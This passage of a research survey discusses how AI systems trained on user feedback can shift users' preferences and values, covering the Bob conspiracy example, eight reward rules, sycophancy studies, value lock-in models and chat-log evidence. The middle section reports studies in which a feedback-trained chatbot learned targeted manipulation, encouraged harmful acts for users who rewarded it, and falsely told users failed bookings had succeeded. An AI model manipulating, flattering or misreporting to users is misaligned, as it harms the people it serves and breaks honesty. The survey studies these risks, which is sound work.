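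Ajmeri and colleagues present this as a research agenda, in a conference track for early ideas. Nobody has yet built the indices or formalised the two thresholds, and the paper contains no simulation. They list other open problems, such as how fast norms and values can change in response to each other before people can no longer coordinate.

### What norm revision can already do

Some software revises norms while a system is running. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, goes beyond the speed-limit supervisor described earlier by having the program adjust fines. In a traffic simulator, cars drive around a ring road under two norms, such as a 50 km/h limit with a fine of €100 and a minimum distance of 2 metres with a fine of €20. The city's objectives are short travel times and few halted cars. From the traffic data, the program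 learns how obeying or breaking each norm relates to these objectives, under different densities of traffic and with or without an obstacle. It uses this and an estimate of how much drivers will pay to do what they prefer to change the fines. In the simulations it quickly found the best fines.

The objectives are the city's, and Dell'Anna and colleagues assume that the estimates of drivers' preferences given to the program are accurate, leaving inaccurate estimates to later work. If a fine made drivers feel entitled to speed, applying it would make the estimates wrong. The program could respond to the increase in speeding, perhaps with a higher fine, and that might well work. But it has no variable for recording that drivers used to slow down without a fine.

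Norm revision can also start from values. In *Nova*, Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021) let software agents negotiate over a set of norms, with each agent revising the proposal to promote the values of the party it represents. In a hospital, the administration might put patient safety first, the legal department privacy, and a government agency national security. People reached better agreements, and reached them faster, when they negotiated against the Nova agent than against a simpler strategy. Nova thus does some of what Ajmeri and colleagues call value-driven norm revision, which they find rare in existing work, but each party's values stay fixed throughout the negotiation.

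### Agreement by changing the members

Ajmeri and colleagues say that a system reaches equilibrium partly by "influencing the values of its member actors". They argue that an organisation whose members never reconsider anything would have to adjust its rules to every passing demand. Their argument is fair, since someone who refuses to wear a mask may, on reflection, find that they care a lot about a colleague with lung disease.

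Conformity could pass for alignment. Suppose a company starts monitoring its employees' screens, and this norm scores −0.5 by the employees' idea of privacy. If the company ends the monitoring, the score rises to 0.5 by both their original values and their later ones. If it instead keeps the monitoring until they get used to it, the score by their later values, A(1|1), may also be 0.5, while the score by their original values, A(1|0), is still −0.5. A(1|1) would be the same if the people who minded most had resigned, or if those who stayed were afraid to complain. An index that measures only the distance between norms and current values gives the company the same score in all these cases, and getting people used to a rule is often easier than changing it.

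Ajmeri and colleagues see part of this problem. They note that no existing metric separates people who comply because they have internalised a norm from people who comply because they fear a sanction, and they want value reflection to respect autonomy and pluralism. A metric for internalisation would identify the frightened employees but not the ones who got used to the monitoring. If the purchase explanation is right, it would also miss the Haifa parents, who had completely internalised their new idea of fairness and had nothing to fear. Those cases lack a reason for the change that the people themselves would accept. Whether people have such a reason is a separate question from whether they have internalised a norm, and it arises on a much larger scale with the contraceptive pill.

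Withdrawing the sanction for a while, as the Haifa centres did, is a useful way to test whether people comply out of fear. If compliance collapses, they were responding to the penalty and only seemed to agree with the norm. If it continues, something more lasting has changed, though possibly for the worse. An organisation could also report two scores, one based on its members' current values and one on their values before the norm. If the scores differ, it could interview the people who left.

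## An AI that changes what its user wants: models with changing rewards

The day-care owners in Haifa set their fine once, whereas developers tune many AI systems to users' reactions by training them on clicks, ratings and approval. This training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good reaction. If a user reacts better after their wishes have changed, training will strengthen the behaviour that changed them, whether or not anyone intended it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a formal model of this problem and used it to compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing wishes an AI should serve. They found a flaw in every rule.

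### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. At each step, the world is in some state and the system takes an action. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function assigns a numerical score to the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps, called the horizon.

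Alignment research usually represents what the user wants with a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in their Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. At each step, the user has a cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects how they judge events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function. The transition function gives the next θ as well as the next state of the world, so the AI's action can change how the user judges its next action.

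Their main example is a man called Bob. At each step an AI system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them makes him a believer, and doing nothing turns him back. He rates the two actions as follows:

| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

In his natural state, Bob doesn't want to see the content even if he becomes a believer, and as a believer he wants to see it even if he stops believing. Over ten steps, always showing the content is worth −1,000 by natural Bob's ratings and 1,000 by the believer's, while never showing it is worth 100 and −1,000, respectively. Carroll and colleagues call this case normatively ambiguous because no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

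It seems reasonable to judge each step by what Bob wants at that step. The first showing scores -100, because he isn't a believer yet, and every later one scores 100. Over two steps the total is 0, against 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps it is 100 against 30, and the gap keeps growing, so the best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can change once, permanently. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average without it, then changing the person gives a higher total reward over a long enough horizon, whether or not they would have agreed to it. Recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time come close to judging each step by the user's current wants, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

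Judging every step by Bob's initial wishes protects him if he starts in his natural state. But if the developers learn his wishes while he is a believer, the AI will keep showing him the content and, if he loses interest, convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, a version of value lock-in that affects one person. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from a single user to a population. Retraining the system from time to time may not help, because if Bob is still a believer, he will ask to stay one.

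Serving someone's initial wishes can also make them miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He doesn't pursue this ambition by himself, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates every step at −10. An AI that serves his original ambition will still push him into poetry and keep him there. An AI that looks only at initial wishes can therefore change those wishes by fulfilling them.

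### Eight rules for deciding whose wishes count

In the table below, r(t, θ) is the reward that a person in state θ gives to step t. The person's state is θ_0 at the start, θ_t at step t, and θ_H at the end. Bob starts in his natural state, and Derek starts with his ambition.

| Rule | What the AI aims for | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Highest sum of r(t, θ_t) | Convert him | Leave him alone |
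| Final reward | Highest sum of r(t, θ_H) | Convert him | Push him to write, then stop at the last step |
| Initial reward | Highest sum of r(t, θ_0) | Leave him alone | Push him to write |
| Natural shifts reward | Highest sum of r(t, θ), averaged over the states the person would probably be in at step t without the AI | Leave him alone | Push him to write |
| Constrained real-time reward | Highest sum of r(t, θ_t), using only policies that let the person's states develop as they would without the AI | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
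| Myopic reward | Highest r(t, θ_t) for the present step, ignoring all later ones | Leave him alone | Push him to write |
| Privileged reward | Highest sum of r(t, θ*), where θ* is a state the designer considers the right one | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every state the person could reach rates at least as high as doing nothing, and that no other such policy improves on for one state without loss to another | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

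The case for final reward is that people often judge better in hindsight. But the AI may have changed the person who does the judging, so converting Bob is rewarded even with a horizon of one step. In Derek's row, the AI stops pushing at the last step, presumably because this brings back the ambitious Derek, who will look back on the poetry with approval. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, resembles final reward because people rate a response after reading it, so a response that flatters them or leaves something out can affect the rating.

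The natural shifts reward avoids freezing people in their initial state by using the wishes they would have developed by themselves, so it gives up any improvement the AI might have helped with. It also fails Derek, who without the AI would have gone on wanting to be a poet. The constrained rule prevents influence by definition, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the only policy left was to do nothing.

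A myopic AI can't plan to change what its user wants for the sake of later reward, but some influence brings reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less afterwards, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. Neither short nor long horizons are safe in general. In one constructed example, influencing the person gives a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, falling by 1 each step after that, while leaving the person alone gives 1 per step. Influence is then the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

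Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right θ*, but picking it is the problem the rule was supposed to solve. Privileging Derek's ambition makes him unhappy, and privileging the values Bob has as a believer leads the AI to convert him when he doesn't believe.

ParetoUD ("UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability") is the only one of the eight rules that never leaves the person worse off, by any of their own standards, than they would be without the AI. Its drawback is that it can rule out every action except inaction, as it does here because the natural Bob objects to every showing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can't do anything unambiguously good, its developers may need to ask whether they should build it.

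### The same numbers with a different story

One technical fix is to make the person's wishes part of the state and use a single reward function that depends on them. Montes and Sierra's measure allows this. Carroll and colleagues reply that the fix either implicitly chooses real-time reward or leaves open which rule to use. In Montes and Sierra's case it would amount to final reward, because they grade only the state at the end of a path. A norm that persuaded everyone to regard the resulting distribution as perfectly equal would score 1.

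Carroll and colleagues also prove that for each of these rules, some ordinary Markov decision process has the same best policies. This process stores the whole history in the state and gives all the reward at the end. An ordinary model can thus express any answer about whose wishes count, so using one doesn't help us choose an answer.

The numbers aren't enough to decide this either. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she rates the nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's numbers are exactly the same. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, though some would find the nudge paternalistic. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two alike. Real-time reward converts Bob and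 nudges Diana, while ParetoUD leaves both alone.

Even if the ratings are correct, real-time reward shows that converting Bob is best for him only if the natural Bob's −100 and the believer's 100 are on the same scale. Comparing them is as doubtful as comparing a score for equality with one for fairness. The natural Bob could exaggerate to protect himself. Over ten steps, he would have to rate the first showing below −800 for inaction to have the higher total reward, and lower still over longer horizons. The believer could then exaggerate too, and neither would have a reason to stop.

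A better objection is that Bob's preferences may not have changed at all. Perhaps he wanted the truth all along, and the AI misled him into believing a conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief shouldn't normally count as a change in reward function. But the available methods for learning rewards from feedback don't reliably separate beliefs from preferences, so an AI trained with them has the same incentive either way. The same difficulty applies to the Haifa parents, who may have learned something about the owner instead of changing their idea of fairness.

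### What happens when the score asks Bob again

Dividing Bob's ratings by 100 puts them on the scale from −1 to 1. Before deployment the AI does nothing, and A(0|0) is 0.1. Afterwards it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, which gives A(1|0) = −1 and A(1|1) = 1. A developer who asks Bob for his current values at each review will report a rise from 0.1 to 1. The change in the AI's behaviour contributes −1.1 to that rise, and the change in Bob's values contributes +2.

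Calculating the parts in the other order makes the report even more misleading. Since A(0|1) is −1, the values part becomes −1.1 and the behaviour part becomes +2. The developer would conclude that Bob had become harder to please and that the AI had responded very well.

Asking Bob again is still necessary, because a score based on his original wishes would ignore any change of mind he had good reasons for. The danger is greatest when the re-elicited score, A(1|1), is also the training target, because the system will then get better at changing what Bob wants. An office that only publishes a misleading score can correct it later.

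### Systems trained on users' reactions

The early evidence came from simulations. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, modelled users whose tastes depend on what a recommender system shows them. The researchers estimated, before deployment, the shifts a system would cause, then penalised it for moving users away from "safe" reference points, such as their initial tastes. The penalised systems kept users much closer to these points. The method is useful for detecting influence, but its reference points resemble the initial and natural shifts rules, so it has the same weaknesses.

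In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted such encouragement. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that their booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.

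The model learned to give harmful encouragement even when only 2 percent of the therapy users would reward it. It identified these users from background information and behaved normally with the others. Adding safety training along the way reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, though it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

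Most of these results don't show users' preferences changing. The therapy users already wanted encouragement, and the model learned to identify them. The closest match to Bob is a setting where users were undecided about something, such as whether to try smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, because users who went ahead always had a good experience and were likely to rate the chatbot higher for it.

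Developers have seen a milder version of the problem in their products. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) notes that OpenAI had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering, and describes flattery as a predictable result of training on approval. Researchers still disagree about how much of it comes from that training. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a comparison of 17 models found that alignment training amplifies flattery. Earlier work had found flattery in models before any such training, but that result didn't hold for OpenAI's models. There is less doubt that flattery is common. In one study, 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 percent of cases.

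### Experiments on users

Simulated users change in the ways their programmers decide. To find out whether real people change too, researchers have recently run experiments, either randomly assigning people to different conversations or having each person take part in different ones.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a 9-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view of acts that a participant had rated below 5 and a more lenient view of those rated above 5. The low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later they were 4.7 and 6.8. Conversations with a neutral chatbot did not change the ratings, and participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and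 convincing.

The persuasive chatbot always pushed people towards the middle, so its effect is hard to distinguish from the ordinary tendency of extreme answers to move towards the middle when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation, but the experiment had so few participants that it needs repeating. It also measured judgments of particular acts, which are narrower than values.

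An AI can influence people without being told to persuade them. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about feminism. When the researchers told the model to argue for or against it, opinions moved in the assigned direction, and they moved further when it argued in favour. When the researchers gave it no side, opinions still moved in favour. The model flattered almost everyone, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with opinion change. Removing the flattery might therefore leave the influence in place.

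Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured something closer to value weights. They gave 200 US adults real dilemmas from people seeking advice, and a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. Some participants discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the others read a fixed text of considerations that the same models had written. The researchers told the models not to recommend anything or argue for any value. Compared with the readers, those who talked with a model gave more importance to personal interests, mainly success and power, relative to social ones. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. It had almost disappeared when participants answered again after considering another dilemma without AI.

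These shifts are larger than any that Bojanowska and colleagues found in Poland in the first weeks of the pandemic. The questionnaires and comparisons differ, so this is only a rough guide. A developer who surveys users at the end of a chat could easily mistake a passing effect of the conversation for a change in the users' value weights. Surveying them later would remove much of this error.

Some shifts probably last longer. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI on a 28-day trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 made it into the analysis. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent (people could choose both). The change depended on the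 topic:

| Assigned conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Suppose a company scores an assistant that discusses personal problems by the share of users who want an AI for this, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In the group with personal conversations, the score rises from −0.37 to −0.14 although the assistant's behaviour doesn't change. The behaviour part of this change is zero, and the values part is the whole 0.23.

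The shift isn't necessarily harmful. In the researchers' shorter experiments, people who had talked with an AI for five minutes rated it as more supportive than they had expected. They may simply have learned what it was like, as people do when they try a new food. Shi and colleagues are more concerned that people will gradually turn away from one another, and point out that they measured stated preferences, not whom people actually turned to. We can't tell from the answers whether the participants in the trial were more like Diana or more like Bob.

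These experiments show that conversations with AI can change what people say they want, and Williams and colleagues show that training on approval can teach a model to exploit its users. None of these studies trained a model on real users' reactions and measured whether it learned to change their values. A company with a large chatbot could run that experiment, and probably already has much of the data.

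### Constructive Alignment

If influence is unavoidable, one can try to govern it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD would recommend inaction too often to be practical. They propose that an AI should pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change them. They describe preferences as layered, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and set five constraints:

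- **Inner coherence.** The layers shouldn't conflict too much. If D_coh measures their disagreement at step t, the sum of γ^t × D_coh over all steps must stay below a tolerance. The factor γ is at most 1 and allows distant conflicts to count for less.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person's dissatisfaction when they look back from the final step must stay below a tolerance.
- **Bounded influence.** The distance between the person's expected preferences with the AI and under a baseline policy must stay below δ_max at every step, and its sum over all steps must not exceed a budget B.
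- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences must not be expected to grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the AI is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The fourth constraint can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the eight rules can't do from the ratings alone. Conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, but a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana. The constraint can use this difference because Kanwal and Tran model beliefs separately from preferences. It doesn't help with the shift that Rahman and colleagues found, since someone who gives more weight to personal success hasn't made a factual mistake.

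Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward. Bob approves of his conversion once he has been converted, so this constraint would allow it. Bounded influence should then stop the conversion, but whether it does depends on a baseline and a budget that Kanwal and Tran don't specify. If the baseline is what would happen without the AI and the budget is small, the AI can't help Diana either, because her change is as large as Bob's. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline in education might be a human tutor, and they concede that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where a person's existing path includes addiction or discrimination.

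The formula for bounded influence also misses some influence because it compares expected preferences. An AI that was equally likely to push someone to the political left or right could leave their expected preferences at the baseline, and so stay within any budget, even though the person would certainly end up with different preferences. Measuring the expected distance from the baseline instead would fix this.

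Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch and say that alignment stays underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. *DeliberationBench* (2026) takes an outside standard from deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss policy proposals and report their views before and after. Its experiment tests whether people who discuss the same proposals with an AI change their attitudes much as the poll participants did, with a control group that chats with the AI about travel. Researchers using this standard don't have to trust either the user's old views or the new ones.

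Warning users is a more modest approach. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found in experiments that a general warning before the conversation gave some protection against an AI that was trying to change people's views. A warning may do less for Rahman and colleagues' participants, whose AI wasn't trying to persuade them of anything. Deliberative polls suit policy proposals, but they can't cover every kind of influence either, since few people would convene one on whether to confide in a chatbot or a friend.

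## A population with AI assistants: close agreement while values fall behind

Bob's AI changed what he wanted, but an assistant can also hold people's values in place while the world around them changes. Value lock-in occurs when a system makes the present values of its users or a society hard to revise. Comparing an assistant's values with its users' may not reveal lock-in, because the two can agree almost perfectly while both fall behind these changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a July 2026 paper by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, uses a mathematical model to show how this could happen. It extends Kanwal and Tran's work on how an AI shapes one person's preferences over time to a society in which everyone has a personal assistant.

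### Users, assistants and a moving environment

The model treats a set of values as a point in space, with one coordinate for each value. It uses three such points for each person: V, the values they hold; M, their assistant's estimate of those values; and E, the environment, which is the set of values that would serve people in their group best under present conditions. An ageing population or a new technology moves E.

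At every step the assistant updates its estimate:

new M = M + λ × (V − M)

With a learning rate λ of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the user's present values. The user's values change as well:

new V = V + α × (M − V) + w × (E − V) + social influence + random exploration

The w term represents what people learn from their own experience of current conditions. Social influence draws their values towards the average of their neighbours' values in a social network. The α term draws their values towards the assistant's estimate, which is always a little out of date because it is based on their past values.

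Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures how much the assistant influences the user, not how well it serves them. They note that it could be called a type of AI influence. They reason that people trust an assistant that fits them closely, so it influences them more.

The probability that a person uses the assistant is e^(−5 × gap²), where the gap is the distance between V and M. If they use it, the assistant acts for them according to M. The probability doesn't depend on E, so people keep relying on an assistant that shares their outdated values. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

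The simulation included 1,000 user-assistant pairs and ran for 10,000 steps in a space of 60 values, 40 shared by the whole society and 20 specific to subgroups. By default, the pull and the learning rate were both 0.1, and w was 0.05. The environment drifted by 0.002 per step, and in some runs it also jumped.

### Slow drift

Suppose the environment moves steadily in one direction at speed v. After a while the user and the assistant move at the same speed, each some distance behind. The assistant closes a tenth of its gap to the user at every step, so to cover 0.002 per step it has to trail by 0.02. The user has to cover 0.002 per step too, while the assistant pulls them back by α × 0.02. Experience therefore has to supply both amounts, which requires 0.05 × lag = 0.002 + 0.02α. In general:

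- the user's lag behind the environment = v × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)
- the gap between user and assistant = v ÷ λ

| Assistant's pull α | User's lag behind the environment | Assistant's lag behind the environment | Gap between user and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The user's lag grows sixfold while the gap stays the same. All three assistants would get the same excellent result on an alignment score based on the gap, and people would use them 99.8 percent of the time.

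The harm is modest at this speed. In the model, a person's benefit from acting on their values is e^(−2 × distance²), where distance is how far those values are from E. This benefit falls from 0.997 with no pull to 0.89 with a pull of 0.5. The lag depends on the ratio of the pull α to the learning rate λ, so a strong pull does little harm if the assistant also learns fast. With a pull of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5, the lag falls back to 0.08.

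However, the simulated environment took each small step in a random direction, and random steps partly cancel. Tomašev and colleagues describe the steady-drift result as a lower bound, but for a purely random drift with the same step size, the model's equations give much smaller lags. Without exploration and social influence, the typical lag is about 0.006, 0.009 and 0.015 for the three strengths of pull, and the corresponding typical gap is 0.0026, 0.0020 and 0.0012. Under random drift, the gap shrinks as the lag grows, so a score based on the gap would improve as people fell further behind.

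### Sudden shocks

In the simulations with sudden shocks, Tomašev and colleagues measured how many steps the population needed to regain 90 percent of its earlier benefit. Recovery took longer when the pull was stronger, especially when it was above 0.25 and the learning rate was below 0.1. Faster learning removed much of the delay.

In one experiment they moved the environment by 1.5 at step 30 of 150 and compared pulls of 0.1 and 0.5. The equations give the following results for the same shock, again without exploration and social influence:

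| Assistant's pull α | Steps to halve the remaining distance, once recovery settles | User's distance from the new environment after 120 steps | Largest gap between user and assistant | Lowest rate of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 31 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 89 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 94% |

An operator who monitored the gap between users' values and their assistants' would be most alarmed by the population that recovered fastest. Users who adapt quickly move away from their assistants' values, notice the difference and use the assistants less. When assistants pull strongly on their users' values, the users barely move away, so they have little reason to stop using them.

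Tomašev and colleagues prove that the system always settles again after a shock, for any positive parameter values, although they describe the strongly influenced population as trapped. The equations imply that users with a pull of 0.5 would come within 0.09 of the new environment about 230 steps after the table ends. In the basic model, lock-in therefore delays adaptation for a long time but never stops it. If the environment keeps moving, users' values follow it at a constant lag.

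The problem gets worse if the environment depends on people's values, as laws and institutions partly do. Tomašev and colleagues add a term that draws E towards the population's average values. If institutions follow public opinion as fast as people learn from experience (a rate of 0.05 for both), the whole society changes at half the speed of outside change with no pull from the assistant, at a third with a pull of 0.1, and at a seventh with a pull of 0.5. They call this double stagnation. The user's lag rises only from 0.02 to 0.034 because the environment has slowed down too, so even a perfect measurement of the lag would miss most of the problem.

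### What depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that each group has exactly one best set of values and that people do worse the further they are from it. If several quite different sets would serve people equally well, the distance from E no longer measures harm. The formulas for the lag still hold, because they require only that experience pushes people in some direction, even if it isn't the best one.

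The assumption that adapting is a success matters more. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a society may drift somewhere bad, for instance by eroding protections for human rights. A lag of 0.24 would then protect people. They prove that a stronger pull always increases total error under steady drift, but without this assumption the proof shows only that a pull delays change, for better or worse. (The history of the contraceptive pill raises the question of how to tell which.)

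Their proposed remedy has the same weakness. Under adaptive alignment, the assistant pulls less strongly on its user when the user's values are far from E, and learns faster until the user has caught up. In a society sliding towards persecution, this would release people from their old values when those values were most useful. The assistant would also have to know E, which the researchers admit a real system could only approximate. The designer of a "privileged reward" for Bob faced the same difficulty.

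The assistant in the model learns only from the user's past values, so it can't help the user understand the world, which is the main reason for having an assistant. Suppose an assistant with a pull of 0.1 also explained changing conditions so well that w doubled to 0.1. The lag would fall from 0.08 to 0.04, the same as with no pull and the original w. Tomašev and colleagues consider the opposite possibility, in which people see the world partly through the assistant's estimate of their values. If half of what they learn comes that way, the lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18. Both effects are plausible, and the model doesn't show which is larger in practice.

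Nobody has measured α, and the experiments on chatbots suggest a different kind of pull. Rahman and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all shifted people's priorities in nearly the same direction. Teng and colleagues' chatbot moved moral judgments towards the middle of the scale because the researchers had told it to. These results look more like another extension of the model, in which the developer's values also influence the assistant's estimate, since in neither study did the AI draw participants back to their own earlier values. Suppose two groups have best values of +1 and −1 on some dimension and no contact with each other, and the developer is at 0. If the estimate is drawn equally to the user and the developer, a pull of 0.1 leaves the groups at +0.5 and −0.5 and their assistants at +0.25 and −0.25. A score based on the gap between each group and its assistant would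 detect the problem in this case.

None of these objections undermines the finding that agreement between user and assistant is no evidence that the user is free to change. That finding doesn't depend on whether E is good or on the exact size of the pull.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In this model, an assistant that agreed perfectly with its user would have no effect on them, because the pull is proportional to the gap between them. But people who hear their own opinion from an apparently independent source may become surer of it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this happens on a large scale. It suggests that language models learn people's beliefs and repeat them back, making people more confident, and that the next version of the model then learns from those people.

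Their formal model has a group of users and one AI, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each user combines their own noisy measurements with the AI's estimate, which the AI has formed from the users' estimates. The users take it for independent evidence, so they count their own evidence twice, and the AI learns from the result. Trust in this model is the weight one party gives another's estimate, where 1 means treating it as just as reliable as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on a wrong answer if

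(number of users) × (AI's trust in each user) × (each user's trust in the AI) > 1

Below that threshold, everyone finds the truth. Above it, confidence grows so fast that new measurements can no longer correct early errors.

With 100 users, lock-in occurs if both kinds of trust are slightly above 0.1, which Qiu and colleagues consider a weak requirement. But it is weak only because the AI adds up its users' confidence. If the AI gave each user a weight of 1/100, lock-in would occur only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust in each individual tends to fall as groups grow.

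They also simulated the loop with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and another copy played an expert authority that summarised all their opinions. After 200 rounds of consulting the authority, the group's opinions had converged near one extreme on each of the four topics. On one topic, views started divided around the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 and ended at about 0.9.

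This simulation is weak evidence about people. The agents and the authority were the same model, so a shared bias could have pushed them to one side. Qiu and colleagues also told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no other source of information. They list more realistic simulations, in which agents also receive new evidence, as future work.

### What chat logs can show

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of lock-in among real users. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their data. It contained 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how widely the concepts were spread across the tree. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely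 related to morality, politics or religion.

The diversity of these concepts fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The stronger result is that, on the main measure, the diversity trend turned downwards on all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. When the researchers compared each of the most active 1 percent of users before and after the switches, diversity was lower afterwards on all six measures, but the effect was statistically significant on only two.

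A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent human data, so the switches can't show that the feedback loop caused the drop. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't sure why the drop happened and call their evidence early-stage.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat overrepresents highly proficient users and contains many automated requests. Copilot's users changed a good deal as a group over six months, mostly because newcomers had different habits, while individuals changed little. A fall in a site's overall diversity could likewise come from a change in who uses it, although Qiu and colleagues guard against this for their most active users by comparing those people with themselves.

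Whether the range of topics and tasks people bring to AI narrows over time depends on the data. Copilot users pursued 10 to 30 percent fewer kinds of tasks and subjects by the end of their histories, while less active WildChat users pursued more. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people. The index of topic diversity per person rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. Over the period of the data, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11 percent to almost 50. So people can talk about more subjects while ChatGPT's suggestions shape more of their conversations. Topic diversity is also a poor stand-in for diversity of values, because someone who starts asking about health and taxes as well as programming hasn't necessarily changed any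 of their values.

Rahman and colleagues measured values directly and found no sign that the participants who talked with an AI converged in how they ranked their values. One task later, however, the spread in how strongly these participants preferred some values to others had fallen by 39 percent relative to the control group. This result comes from one short conversation, so we can infer little from it about years of daily use.

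### What a measure would have to track

The dated scores used so far can't detect lock-in reliably. In Haifa and in Bob's case, the score by the old values showed a problem that the score by the new ones missed. With lock-in, both scores may look good. For example, twenty steps after the shock of 1.5, the estimate of the assistant with a pull of 0.5 is 0.10 away from the user's current values and 0.20 away from the values they held before the shock, but 0.76 away from the values they would have reached without the pull.

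That last number requires a comparison group. Nobody can observe E, but researchers can give similar people assistants with different amounts of influence and periodically ask them about their values. Qiu and colleagues call for such randomised trials. They think AI companies are best placed to run them, and suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. A company could also limit how far back an assistant's memory goes for randomly chosen users, which would change the learning rate in Tomašev and colleagues' model. If people whose assistants rely on older information revise their values more slowly, that would be fairly direct evidence of lock-in.

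Under steady drift, all three groups in the model change at the same speed, so measuring how fast their values change would not distinguish them. The groups differ in how far their values have moved and in how fast they respond to a shock. A panel survey already running when a pandemic or a new technology arrived could measure both, but it would have to follow the same people and count newcomers separately, as Hicke and Tomlinson's results show.

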